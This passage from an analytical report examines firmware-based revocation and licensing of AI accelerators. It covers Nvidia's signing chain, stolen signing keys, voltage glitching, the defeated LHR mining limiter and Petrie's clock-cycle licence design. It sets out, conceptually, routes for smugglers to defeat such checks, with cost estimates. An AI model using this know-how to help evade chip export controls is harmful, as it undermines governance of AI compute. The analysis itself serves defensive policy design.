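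The mildest way for firmware to refuse a revoked chip is to run it slowly, and the Nouveau driver provides some accidental evidence of how well this holds up. Raising a GPU's clock speed takes signed power-management firmware. According to Airlie's slides, the signed firmware Nvidia supplied for Nouveau left this function out, so newer cards ran far below their normal speed under that driver. Corbet reports that full speed became possible only when Nouveau gained support for the GSP firmware in late 2023. For about nine years, then, capable programmers who badly wanted faster cards did not get past the signature. However, they were volunteers writing software for public distribution, and anyone who needed the speed could install Nvidia's own driver, an easy alternative that the buyer of a revoked chip would not have.

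A revoked chip that is slowed down also keeps some value. A thousand accelerators running at a tenth of their normal speed do the work of a hundred, but take up a thousand slots and use a good deal of power. Slowing chips this much would ruin most smuggling businesses, while a lawful owner whose chip Nvidia had revoked by mistake could at least finish a job or move data off the machine.

### A settings store that already exists

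A chip that stored a lasting record of its revocation would not need to check the list again at every start. Nvidia's GPUs can already store settings that persist across restarts. Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) is an interface, reached through the FSP, for reading and changing a device's configuration without a firmware update. The kernel documentation calls the settings "knobs", and they include the memory's error-correction mode, the vGPU mode, the confidential computing mode and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next start, and a persistent value, which the card stores in its InfoROM memory and applies at later starts. Nova reads the vGPU knob before it loads any firmware.

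PRC shows that an H100 can store a setting that persists across restarts and changes its behaviour. None of the documented knobs relates to revocation, but in principle Nvidia could add one that marks the chip as revoked and have the FSP read it before starting the FMC.

Unlike existing settings, a revocation setting would have to work against the owner's wishes. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, whoever runs the host computer can switch confidential mode on or off and reset the GPU to apply the change. If a revocation setting worked the same way, the owner could turn it off. To prevent this, the FSP would have to accept a change only from a command that is signed by Nvidia and names that particular chip. It would also have to reject replays of old commands that cleared the setting.

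The storage is also a weakness, because the confidential-mode setting is in a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and a well-equipped workshop can rewrite that chip without going through the FSP. Fuses inside the GPU would resist this, since nobody can restore a blown fuse, but then Nvidia could not undo a mistaken revocation. Whatever the storage, an offline machine would never receive the revocation command, which is the reason for operating licences.

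### Stolen signing keys

The check depends on Nvidia keeping its private signing key secret. Anyone who stole the key that signs the FMC could remove the check, sign the altered firmware and distribute it. The same file would work on every chip that trusts the key. Because the key in a chip's ROM cannot be changed, Nvidia could repair the chips only by switching them to a spare key, if it had provided one at manufacture.

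Thieves have stolen a different kind of signing key from Nvidia before. In February 2022, the LAPSUS$ group took hardware schematics, firmware, drivers, and email addresses and password hashes for more than 71,000 accounts (Threatpost, 2022). It later published some of this, including documentation on Falcon, the processor type that checks signatures on Ampere. The group asked $1 million for a way around the mining limiter and demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that Nvidia confirmed losing employee passwords and "some Nvidia proprietary information", but not the terabyte of data the group claimed to have taken.

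The stolen data included two certificates for signing Windows software. Within days, researchers found malicious programs that carried Nvidia's signature. Threatpost lists Mimikatz, which steals passwords, along with several remote-control tools and a Windows driver. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* traces this to an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Microsoft's head of operating-system security advised administrators to set a policy blocking the affected drivers, but one security engineer thought this impractical for most Windows users.

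Windows accepts programs signed with the stolen keys as Nvidia's, but a GPU's boot ROM rejects firmware signed with them because it checks against a different key. The published accounts of the theft do not list any key for signing GPU firmware. Companies normally keep their most important signing keys in sealed devices that produce signatures without releasing the key, so a thief who copies files does not get them. However, an intruder who could submit files to such a device could have them signed without obtaining the key.

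The Windows episode also shows how hard it is to withdraw a signing key that a lot of old software depends on. It is harder still with a boot ROM, because the ROM can't be updated, whereas Microsoft could send its users an update. The ROM also has no trustworthy clock for checking whether a certificate has expired.

### Faults in code that Nvidia signed

A signature shows where firmware came from, but signed firmware can still contain bugs. The owner controls the driver and can use it to send the GSP firmware any message. If the firmware mishandles an unusual one, the owner might exploit the error to run other code on the GSP after the signature check has passed. The firmware accepts many types of command, which gives the owner many places to look for such an error.

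Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in this channel in confidential mode. The driver encrypted its commands but left most of the surrounding bookkeeping data readable, including the pointers that mark which message comes next. By changing the pointers, an attacker on the host could repeat, reorder or drop commands. This did not let the attacker run code on the GSP, and it would not help the owner of a revoked chip, who can already send commands in any order. Still, a small group of outside researchers was able to find these faults in a feature that Nvidia had designed to resist a hostile host.

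An exploitable bug of the more serious kind works on thousands of chips, because every chip with the same firmware has it. A modified driver can repeat the attack automatically at each start. AI models are making such bugs easier to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models, tested without their safeguards, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, by routes that nobody had planted. Nvidia cannot fix a bug in the boot ROM of a chip it has already sold. It can fix a bug in the GSP firmware with a new release, but an owner who benefits from the bug will keep the old version.

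This favors putting the check as early as possible. The FMC is a small program with one job, and it finishes before the driver can send the GSP firmware any of the many commands it accepts. If the FMC refuses to start the much larger GSP firmware, an error in that firmware cannot undo the refusal. However, the FMC can only refuse outright, because the milder refusals need the GSP firmware to be running.

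Nvidia might also sign a build without the check and release it by accident, as it did in March 2021 with a developer driver that lifted the mining limit. For that one version of the software, the effect is the same as if someone had stolen the key. The signature is genuine, anyone can copy the file, and it works on every chip of that model until something in the chip blocks that version. To prevent this, Nvidia could sign test builds with a separate key that chips on sale reject. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention fuses that control whether a GPU permits debugging, so Nvidia already distinguishes development chips from the ones it sells. But Nvidia has to sign some builds with the production key to test them on ordinary hardware, and somebody could leak one.

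### Physical attacks on the chip

An owner who cannot bypass the signature check with software might disturb the circuit that performs it. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disrupts the chip's power supply at a chosen moment so that the processor makes an error or skips a step. If it skips the comparison that would have rejected the firmware, the chip continues as though the signature were valid.

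Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in its driver-assistance computer and Mercedes-Benz in its dashboard system. Voltage glitching bypassed all of the chip's boot security. It let the researchers re-enable a disabled bootloader, run their own code with the highest privileges, and extract the bootloader's firmware and the keys that decrypt later stages. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes fault-injection attacks on the AMD security processor, which also starts from ROM and checks signed firmware.

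The Tegra X2 is not a data-centre GPU, and Bittner and colleagues note that it lacked countermeasures. Hopper has them, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud. It is unclear how well they would work against a determined laboratory, and Nvidia makes no promise about it. Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside what confidential computing protects against. Opening the package to probe the silicon is harder still, and Gu and colleagues note that this is likely to ruin the chip.

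Unlike a stolen key or a firmware bug, a glitch has to be repeated on every chip. It also has to be repeated at every start, though Bittner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could leave a small circuit on the board to do this. The need to work on each chip is the strongest protection that firmware offers, but accelerators are expensive enough to justify a lot of manual work. If a technician could modify four chips a day, ten technicians could modify 10,000 in about a year. At $100,000 per technician, including equipment, the labour would cost $100 a chip. If one chip in twenty broke and each was worth $25,000, breakage would add an average of $1,250 for every chip attempted. A smuggler would probably accept both costs.

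A physical attack on one chip can also lead to a software attack on all of them. An attacker who extracts decrypted firmware from a single GPU can search it for bugs. If the firmware is signed with RSA, the attacker can't extract the signing key from the chip, because the chip never contains it. Earlier designs may be weaker. Nvidia describes the firmware protection of its 2017 Volta generation as AES authentication, which uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code. If Volta chips shared such a key, extracting it from one would let an attacker make altered firmware that would pass the check on the others.

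### Who controls each layer

The table lists the layers in order from CUDA down to the silicon. A check in a lower layer is harder for the owner to tamper with using software, but it is also harder for Nvidia to add to chips already in use.

| Layer | Who can change it | What verifies it | What defeats a check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA's user-mode driver | The owner, by altering the compiled file | Nothing in the GPU | Reverse engineering it once and copying the altered file |
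| Kernel driver (open modules) | The owner, by editing the source code | The operating system, if the owner leaves that setting on | Deleting the check and rebuilding |
| GSP firmware | Nvidia; the owner chooses which signed release to load | The Booter on Ampere, the FMC on Hopper | An older release, a bug, a signed build without the check, or running without GSP firmware on some older chips |
| Booter or FMC | Nvidia; the owner again chooses the release | SEC2's boot ROM on Ampere, the FSP on Hopper | An older release, a bug, a stolen signing key, or glitching each chip |
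| Start-up firmware stored on the card (FWSEC, FSP firmware) | Nvidia; the owner decides whether to install an update | The boot ROM, and on some boards an external controller | Never installing the version with the check, a bug, a stolen signing key, or glitching each chip |
| Persistent settings (PRC) | The owner, for existing settings such as confidential mode | For a revocation setting, the FSP would have to check a signed command | Keeping the command from arriving, or rewriting the memory chip |
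| Boot ROM and fuses | Nobody can change the ROM after manufacture; fuses change in one direction only | Nothing; the chip starts from here | A permanent flaw in the ROM, or a physical attack on each chip |

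## What Nvidia's mining limiter showed

Between February 2021 and October 2022, Nvidia's software slowed some of its graphics cards when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit had to withstand owners who controlled the computers and stood to make money by removing it. The owner of a revoked accelerator is in much the same position, and there are few other cases to learn from.

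Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on miners to confirm its transactions. Their computers ran guesses through a mathematical function called a hash, and the first miner to find a result that met a target earned new coins. A graphics card's income depended on its hash rate, the number of guesses it could test per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). In early 2021 an RTX 3090, Nvidia's fastest consumer card, reached about 121 MH/s and earned around $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and gamers found them sold out in shops.

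### The RTX 3060 and driver 470.05

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before it began selling the RTX 3060. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, which had no display outputs. It planned no limit for cards it had already sold.

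Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last. Miners would need to crack only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Nvidia had also been shipping a laptop version of the card since January, so anyone trying already had unrestricted driver code to start from.

Nvidia was confident that nobody could remove the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes a tweet from the day of the announcement in which Bryan Del Rizzo, the company's head of communications, wrote that "it's not just a driver thing" and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware) would prevent this. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that Nvidia also ruled out restoring full speed with an older driver.

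The first report of a bypass was wrong, based on screenshots of a different cryptocurrency being mined. Nvidia made a real bypass possible in March, when it gave developers and Windows testers a preview driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter's code. The Japanese site PC Watch found that miners using it could avoid the limit without modifying the driver or BIOS. By 15 March, 18 days after the RTX 3060 went on sale, two German sites had measured the card mining at full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021).

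Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". Copies were already easy to find on other sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained why withdrawing the driver made little difference. The driver had no expiry date, and the card accepted it as genuine Nvidia software. Every earlier driver for the desktop RTX 3060 had included the limit, so this was the first version that let miners avoid it, and they could keep using it indefinitely. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card would make a profit of about $5 a day. At that rate, it would pay back its $329 launch price in about 66 days.

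Still, the leaked driver didn't remove the limit from every card. It was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also kept working. These tested for signs that a card was in a mining machine, such as a narrow connection to the motherboard or the lack of a monitor.

### Driver code or a signed lock

Commentators disagreed about what had failed. TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter was "purely driver based" and that claims of a secure handshake were empty, since one driver could remove the limit with no change to the card. Smith thought that the signature checks on the driver and BIOS were real and had worked as designed, because they existed to reject altered software and driver 470.05 was not altered.

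The leak can't settle this, because it would have had the same result either way. A driver modified by an outsider would be a better test. If one had removed the limit, that would have shown that the signatures were missing or useless, but none of these accounts describes such a driver. Tom's Hardware says some miners seemed to need a hacked BIOS alongside the leaked driver, which would count against Smith's view if confirmed, though the site's own test card did not need one.

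Smith's account also has a problem, because a GPU checks the signed firmware in a driver package but not the driver itself. Nvidia may have put part of the limiter in that firmware, which would reconcile the handshake Del Rizzo described with what the German sites measured. This is a guess, because Nvidia never published the design.

For someone designing a revocation check, Smith's reading is more worrying than TechPowerUp's. On TechPowerUp's reading, the episode merely confirms that a check in a driver is weak and provides little evidence about firmware. Smith's reading implies that a vendor can build the signature scheme correctly and still lose the restriction through one careless release.

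### The revised cards of May 2021

Nvidia could not fix the RTX 3060s it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or later. That driver was newer than the leaked one, despite its lower number, and the leaked driver would not work on the new cards. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) made an educated guess that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in each new chip so that it rejected older BIOS versions. The newer BIOS would then require a newer driver, which would enforce the limit, or at least help to.

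Later that month Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia's Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit did not apply to cards people had already bought. Nvidia left out the RTX 3090. Smith (2021) attributed this to the card's $1,500 price, which made it a poorer investment for miners, in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*.

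The new version was stricter. Shilov's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti* reported a test in which a revised RTX 3060 mined at 20–22 MH/s, half its unrestricted speed. The limit took effect immediately, whereas the original RTX 3060 had started at about 40 MH/s and then slowed, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia also rolled out the new version quickly. In November, its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* stated that nearly all the desktop cards it shipped from that generation had the limiter.

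### From half speed to full speed

On 15 August 2021, three months after the revised cards appeared, the developers of the mining program NBMiner released a version that reached 68–70% of full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). KitGuru's *Mining software devs chip away at Nvidia RTX 30 LHR performance limitations* reported that NBMiner held the card to a chosen fraction of its full speed. This suggests that the limiter, which NBMiner left on, reacted only when a card's activity looked enough like mining at full speed, and that NBMiner kept just below that point.

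In October another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time as Ethereum. The limiter did not slow the second one. Both methods seem to have worked by making mining harder to recognise.

In December 2021 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that a complete unlock would not be possible because the limited cards worked only with Nvidia's own drivers, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). Newer drivers undid some of NBMiner's gains. Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs* reported that by February 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti with a recent driver was back down to around 60 MH/s.

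The most widely reported claim that someone had broken the limiter's firmware was false. It concerned a tool called the LHR v2 Unlocker, whose developer, known only as Sergey, said it would restore full speed by rewriting the card's BIOS and installing modified drivers. The installer instead infected a Windows component with malware and left the limit in place, according to PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate* (2022).

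Kress's prediction held for five months. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, one of the largest providers of mining software, announced that it had fully unlocked the limited cards, in a statement that The Cryptonomist reproduced. The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash's software ran only on Windows at first, and the company did not say how it worked, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond, as Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, suggests. (PC Gamer noted that the Lapsus$ hackers had threatened to publish a bypass earlier that year but apparently never did.)

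Independent tests supported NiceHash's claim. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the Polish site Benchmark.pl measured an RTX 3080 Ti at 117 MH/s, up from 85–88. The lower figure is about 74% of the higher one, so it probably already included a partial bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that the site's own card went from 77 to 108–110 MH/s, and that testing stopped there because the memory was getting too hot. A couple of users with RTX 3060s that had the limiter saw no improvement.

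The best record of the whole sequence comes from 2Miners, a service that pools miners' work and shares out the earnings. It estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti without the limiter would reach 116 MH/s:

| Date | Software | RTX 3080 Ti hash rate | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2021 | Limiter fully effective | 64 MH/s | 55% |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner 39.0 | 77–78 MH/s | 67% |
| 24 November 2021 | NBMiner 40.1 | 83–85 MH/s | 72% |
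| 8 May 2022 | NBMiner 41.0 | 115–118 MH/s | 100% |

NBMiner's full unlock came one day after NiceHash's, and a third company, Kryptex, announced its own at about the same time. Either several teams were close to a solution or they learned from one another quickly.

The third version did not last much longer. In early May, Tom's Hardware found that its 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 was still limited to around 65 MH/s. On 19 May NiceHash announced software that reached 90% of full speed on the two remaining models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Tom's Hardware calculated that this meant about 104 MH/s for the RTX 3080 in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). One reader commented that NBMiner had achieved the same more than a week earlier.

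Within days, Nvidia restored the limit in its next driver, 512.95. Mui's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* describes an RTX 3060 that mined at 25 MH/s with the limit and 46 MH/s without it. On 25 May, Kryptex's *Do not update your Nvidia driver* (2022) told miners not to update. Those who already had could go back to the previous driver, because the cards' minimum driver version was set at the factory and the new release did not raise it.

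| Version | First sold | Time until partial failure | Time until full failure | Layer that gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (original RTX 3060) | February 2021 | 18 days; full speed, but only in some configurations | About 14 months | At first the driver, through a genuine release without the full limiter; later undisclosed |
| Second (revised cards) | May 2021 | 3 months; about 70% | Just under 12 months | At first probably the recognition of mining; later undisclosed, but a new driver could repair it |
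| Third (RTX 3050, 12-gigabyte RTX 3080) | Early 2022 | Under 5 months; about 90% | NiceHash had not reached 100% by 19 May 2022 | Undisclosed |

### How the limiter ended

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. About a month later, Nvidia released driver 522.25, which removed the limiter. The release notes did not mention this, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), and owners discovered it themselves. PC Gamer confirmed the removal in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) after mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with nearly the same algorithm. Its RTX 3080 Ti mined at 75 MH/s with an older driver and at more than 103 MH/s with the new one.

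TechPowerUp interpreted the limiter's removal as a last attempt to sell leftover cards to miners. PC Gamer found this implausible because a miner would by then have needed about 600 MH/s from a 300-watt card to break even. The simpler explanation is that the limiter no longer had a purpose.

It is unclear whether the limiter did what Nvidia wanted. In December 2021 cards were still selling well above their list prices, and Kress said that Nvidia did not know what share of them went to miners. Sales of the CMP cards fell from $266 million in one quarter to $105 million in the next, and then to $24 million, though they should have held up if the limiter had been pushing miners towards those cards. HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* cites the $24 million figure as a sign that the limiter was not much of a deterrent.

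The CMP cards were a poor product, which weakens this evidence. The fastest of the first four reached 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts and could later be sold to a gamer. In TechPowerUp's view, only the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining brought demand down.

### Recognising a chip instead of a type of work

The limiter had to determine what a program was doing, whereas a revocation check only has to identify the chip it is running on. Petrie (2024) proposes operating licences for AI chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, and expects the necessary changes to be "probably simpler" than the mining restrictions for this reason.

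Billy Tallis made a similar point in 2021, in a comment under Smith and Cutress's article. He wrote that Nvidia's difficulty lay in knowing when to lock the lock, "not in making a secure lock". He compared the limiter to an antivirus engine and expected other programs to trigger it by mistake. Another commenter disagreed, saying that cryptocurrencies are much less adaptable than viruses because changing a currency's algorithm means splitting the currency in two. Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to spot, since it consists almost entirely of random memory accesses, as Smith noted.

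For ordinary users, the limiter's recognition of mining worked well. Puget Systems, a workstation builder, compared RTX 3070s with and without the limiter in video editing, rendering and building 3D models from photographs. The limited card was no slower in any of the programs tested. Recognition failed only against people trying to evade it, and they needed three months to raise mining from half speed to 70% of full speed.

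A chip's identity is much harder to disguise than a program's behaviour. If the firmware reads the identity from the chip's own fuses, the owner has no equivalent of mining two currencies at once or running slightly below a threshold. The August and October 2021 bypasses therefore provide very little evidence about revocation.

Petrie's remark is about how hard the check is to build, though, and a check that is easy to build may still be easy to remove. Simplicity may even help the attacker if the check is in a driver, because a revocation check comes down to one decision, whereas the limiter had several tests, some of which survived the 470.05 leak. Firmware does benefit from simplicity, because a short program has fewer bugs to exploit.

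### Failures that would also affect revocation

Of the limiter's failures, the 470.05 leak matters most for revocation because it had nothing to do with recognising mining. A similar release could undo any check that depends on signed software, even if the chip's identity is easy to read.

Nvidia's remedy worked only for new cards. The raised minimum driver version kept the leaked driver off the revised RTX 3060s, but owners of earlier ones could keep using it. The same thing happened in May 2022, when Nvidia released a repaired driver and miners declined to install it. The limiter never reached cards sold in 2020. Smith and Cutress explained that owners of those cards could keep their existing drivers, and Tom's Hardware thought that limiting the cards afterwards would have caused an uproar. Most accelerators already smuggled are in the same position as the 2020 cards, because they left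 the factory before any revocation check existed.

The full bypass of May 2022 is harder to interpret because NiceHash kept its method secret. The method depended on something in the driver, since a new driver stopped it, but nothing more is known. It could have exploited the way the limiter recognized mining, which would make it irrelevant to revocation. Or it could have disabled the limiter's code while the driver was running, which would be a direct precedent for defeating a revocation check in a driver. Nvidia published the source code of its Linux driver that same month, but this probably played no part, because NiceHash's bypass was for Windows and did not need the code.

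None of this amounts to a confirmed break of Nvidia's signed firmware, but that is only weak evidence that a firmware check would have withstood attack. Miners had easier ways around the limiter, first through Nvidia's mistake and later through the driver, so they had little reason to attack the firmware.

### Who attacked it and what they could earn

The people who defeated the limiter worked openly. NiceHash and Kryptex were established companies competing for users, and NBMiner's developers had been working on their program since 2018. Evading the limiter broke no export law, so they could advertise each advance, collect complaints from users and fix the problems in the next release. A group that unlocked revoked accelerators could not operate this openly in the United States, but perhaps could in a country whose government objects to the export controls.

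In May 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day at full speed, so raising it from 72% to 100% of that speed added only about $1 a day. The $25,000 assumed earlier as the extra value of a working accelerator comes to about $17 a day over four years, so unlocking 10,000 accelerators would be worth as much per day as completing the unlock on 170,000 graphics cards. Smugglers would therefore have at least as much reason to pay for the engineering as miners did.

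Owners of revoked accelerators might find fewer people to help them bypass the restriction. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a limited graphics card and experiment on it, and hobbyists all over the world did. A revoked H100 costs far more and is no use for gaming if the experiment fails. The fake unlocker points to another risk for buyers. Installing an anonymous developer's modified driver on a cluster gives that developer access to everything on it, including any AI models being trained there. A large operation would probably hire its own engineers instead.

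The H100 also has a security processor, which the cards of 2021 lacked. It should make a check in firmware harder to defeat, but it doesn't protect a check in CUDA or the driver. Data-centre operators can also keep an old driver more easily than gamers can. Driver 512.95 added support for a new instalment of *Hitman 3*, so a gamer who also mined had to choose between the new driver and the old one. A company running one kind of AI job on thousands of identical machines can settle on one set of software and stop updating it.

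### Nvidia's reasons for keeping it

Nvidia presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers, but the company also had financial reasons for it. Smith points out that CMP cards sold for higher prices and that miners could not later resell them to gamers. In 2018, after an earlier mining boom collapsed, used cards had flooded the market and hurt Nvidia's sales. But a card sold to a miner earned Nvidia as much as one sold to a gamer, and several readers of these articles suspected that the 470.05 leak was deliberate. Nothing supports this, and Nvidia worked to repair the damage.

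Nvidia then kept working on the limiter for over a year, releasing revised chips, a third version and at least two rounds of drivers that undid bypasses, so lost interest does not explain the limiter's failure. But Nvidia alone decided when to strengthen or drop the limiter, and dropped it without an announcement once it no longer had a commercial reason to keep it. A revocation scheme that relied on the vendor's goodwill could end the same way, perhaps while smuggled chips were still valuable.

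### Slowing, stopping and the value of delay

The limiter slowed cards without stopping them, which helped the people attacking it. They could watch the hash rate while they experimented, and each partial success was worth money to their users. NBMiner went from 67% to 72% to 100% of the full hash rate over nine months. If firmware refuses to start a revoked chip, an attacker gets no benefit until the bypass fully works, although success is just as easy to recognise.

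Researchers who study throttling for AI chips often prefer it to a complete stop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic, because not every threat calls for it and other work on the same system would suffer. But that paper is about chips that lawful owners normally run at full speed, and its argument is much weaker for a smuggled chip, where the authority wants all of the work to end. Throttling is also a less certain barrier on existing hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research into how people could circumvent it on current chips, and the mining limiter is some of the best available evidence on this.

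The limiter still reduced miners' output considerably before it failed. Based on 2Miners' measurements, an RTX 3080 Ti that mined from the beginning of June 2021 until 8 May 2022, with each new version of NBMiner installed on the day it came out, would have lost about a third of its output. The loss was 45% for the first 75 days, 33% for the next 101 and 28% for the last 165. Owners who updated their mining software later, or who installed Nvidia's newer drivers, lost more.

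A complete refusal that lasted as long would seriously hurt a smuggler's customer, who would lose 11 months' work from each chip while newer accelerators came onto the market and the refused ones lost value. But human specialists took those 11 months in 2021 and 2022, and AI agents have since made reverse engineering much faster. The delay would also happen only once. Someone who bought a limited RTX 3080 Ti in June 2022 could run it at full speed on the first day, using software that others had spent a year developing.

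## Old versions, expiring licences and rollback protection

When Nvidia repaired its mining limiter in May 2022, miners kept the driver they already had. The holder of a diverted accelerator can avoid a revocation check in the same way, by running an old, working driver and firmware and never updating them. This frozen software defeats a blocklist without reverse engineering or physical attack.

### How frozen software defeats a blocklist

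Suppose a smuggler sets up an H100 in March with the current driver and firmware. In June investigators trace the shipment, and the authority revokes the chip. In July Nvidia releases firmware with a blocklist that includes the chip, but the smuggler does not install it. The March firmware predates the revocation, so any blocklist in it cannot include the chip. That firmware still has a genuine Nvidia signature, so the chip will accept it at every start and keep running until it breaks.

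Firmware on Nvidia's own servers stays at its current version unless the owner updates it. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, states that firmware does not download automatically and that administrators must get it from a support portal. The *Known Issues* for the DGX H100 and H200 has the same notice.

An expiry date on the blocklist would not help, even if firmware checked it, because the GPU gets the date from the owner's computer. But the chip can measure how long it has been running by counting its own clock cycles. The firmware could require a newer list after a fixed number of cycles and stop the chip if none arrived. Every chip could use the same file, so the authority would not need to know who owned which chip. This would defeat frozen software, but it would make the blocklist work like an operating licence, because the chip would need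 a continuing supply of new signed files to keep running.

### Running by default or stopping by default

A chip that receives no new messages keeps running under a blocklist but eventually stops under an operating licence, because each licence permits only a limited amount of use before the chip needs another. The authority can therefore revoke a licensed chip by no longer issuing licences for it. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an off-switch has to work this way, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

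| Situation | Blocklist | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler keeps a revoked chip offline | The list never arrives, and the chip keeps running | The chip stops once it has used up its licences |
| A lawful owner runs an isolated network | The chip runs with no extra work | Staff have to bring in licence files regularly |
| The issuing service breaks down | Chips keep running | Lawful chips stop too, if the service stays down for long enough |
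| The authority has not yet discovered a diversion | The chip keeps running | The chip keeps running if someone can still obtain licences for it |

Licences mostly inconvenience lawful owners, especially those with isolated networks. The inconvenience should be bearable, because someone can carry the licences in, as with the tokens in porby's scheme. In the 2024 paper, Petrie suggests that owners of isolated chips collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal.

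A licence can't detect smuggling by itself, as the last row of the table shows. A front company that bought accelerators with false paperwork could keep requesting licences for them and email the files to whoever has the chips. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, with the regulator refusing further licences for any chips found to be missing. The front company would then have to keep up its deception for years, whereas under a blocklist it only has to do so until the chips are delivered.

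### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie's 2024 design adds a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with three entries: the identity of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file. Once the chip has verified and started its firmware, the firmware does the following:

1. It looks in local memory for an unused licence. The memory can hold several, so that the chip need not interrupt its work whenever one runs out.
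2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the allowance is reasonable (a negative one would fail). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware file, so the vendor's signature on the firmware prevents an owner from substituting another key.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number permanently and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
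4. While the chip runs, the meter counts down by one for each clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and refuses to compute until a valid one arrives.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. An AI chip probably also has several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. The sample licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. Nvidia's *H100 PCIe GPU Product Brief* (2022) gives a top clock speed of 1,755 MHz, or 1.755 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last

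10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

At the card's base speed of 1,125 MHz, the allowance would last 10.3 days, but the chip would do no more work in total. The allowance runs down with use and has no expiry date, so a licence that an owner puts aside stays valid indefinitely.

### Reusing and stockpiling licences

Without a reliable record of used licences, an owner could reuse the same licence indefinitely. If the record were kept in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory's contents, use the licence, and then restore the copy. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old record would also have a valid signature.

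Fuses solve the problem, because nobody can restore a blown one. Petrie proposes using spare fuse bits in the chip, and one simple scheme blows one bit for each licence, so 100 bits can count only 100 licences. The bits cannot hold an ordinary binary count, because going from 01 to 10 would mean turning a 1 back into a 0.

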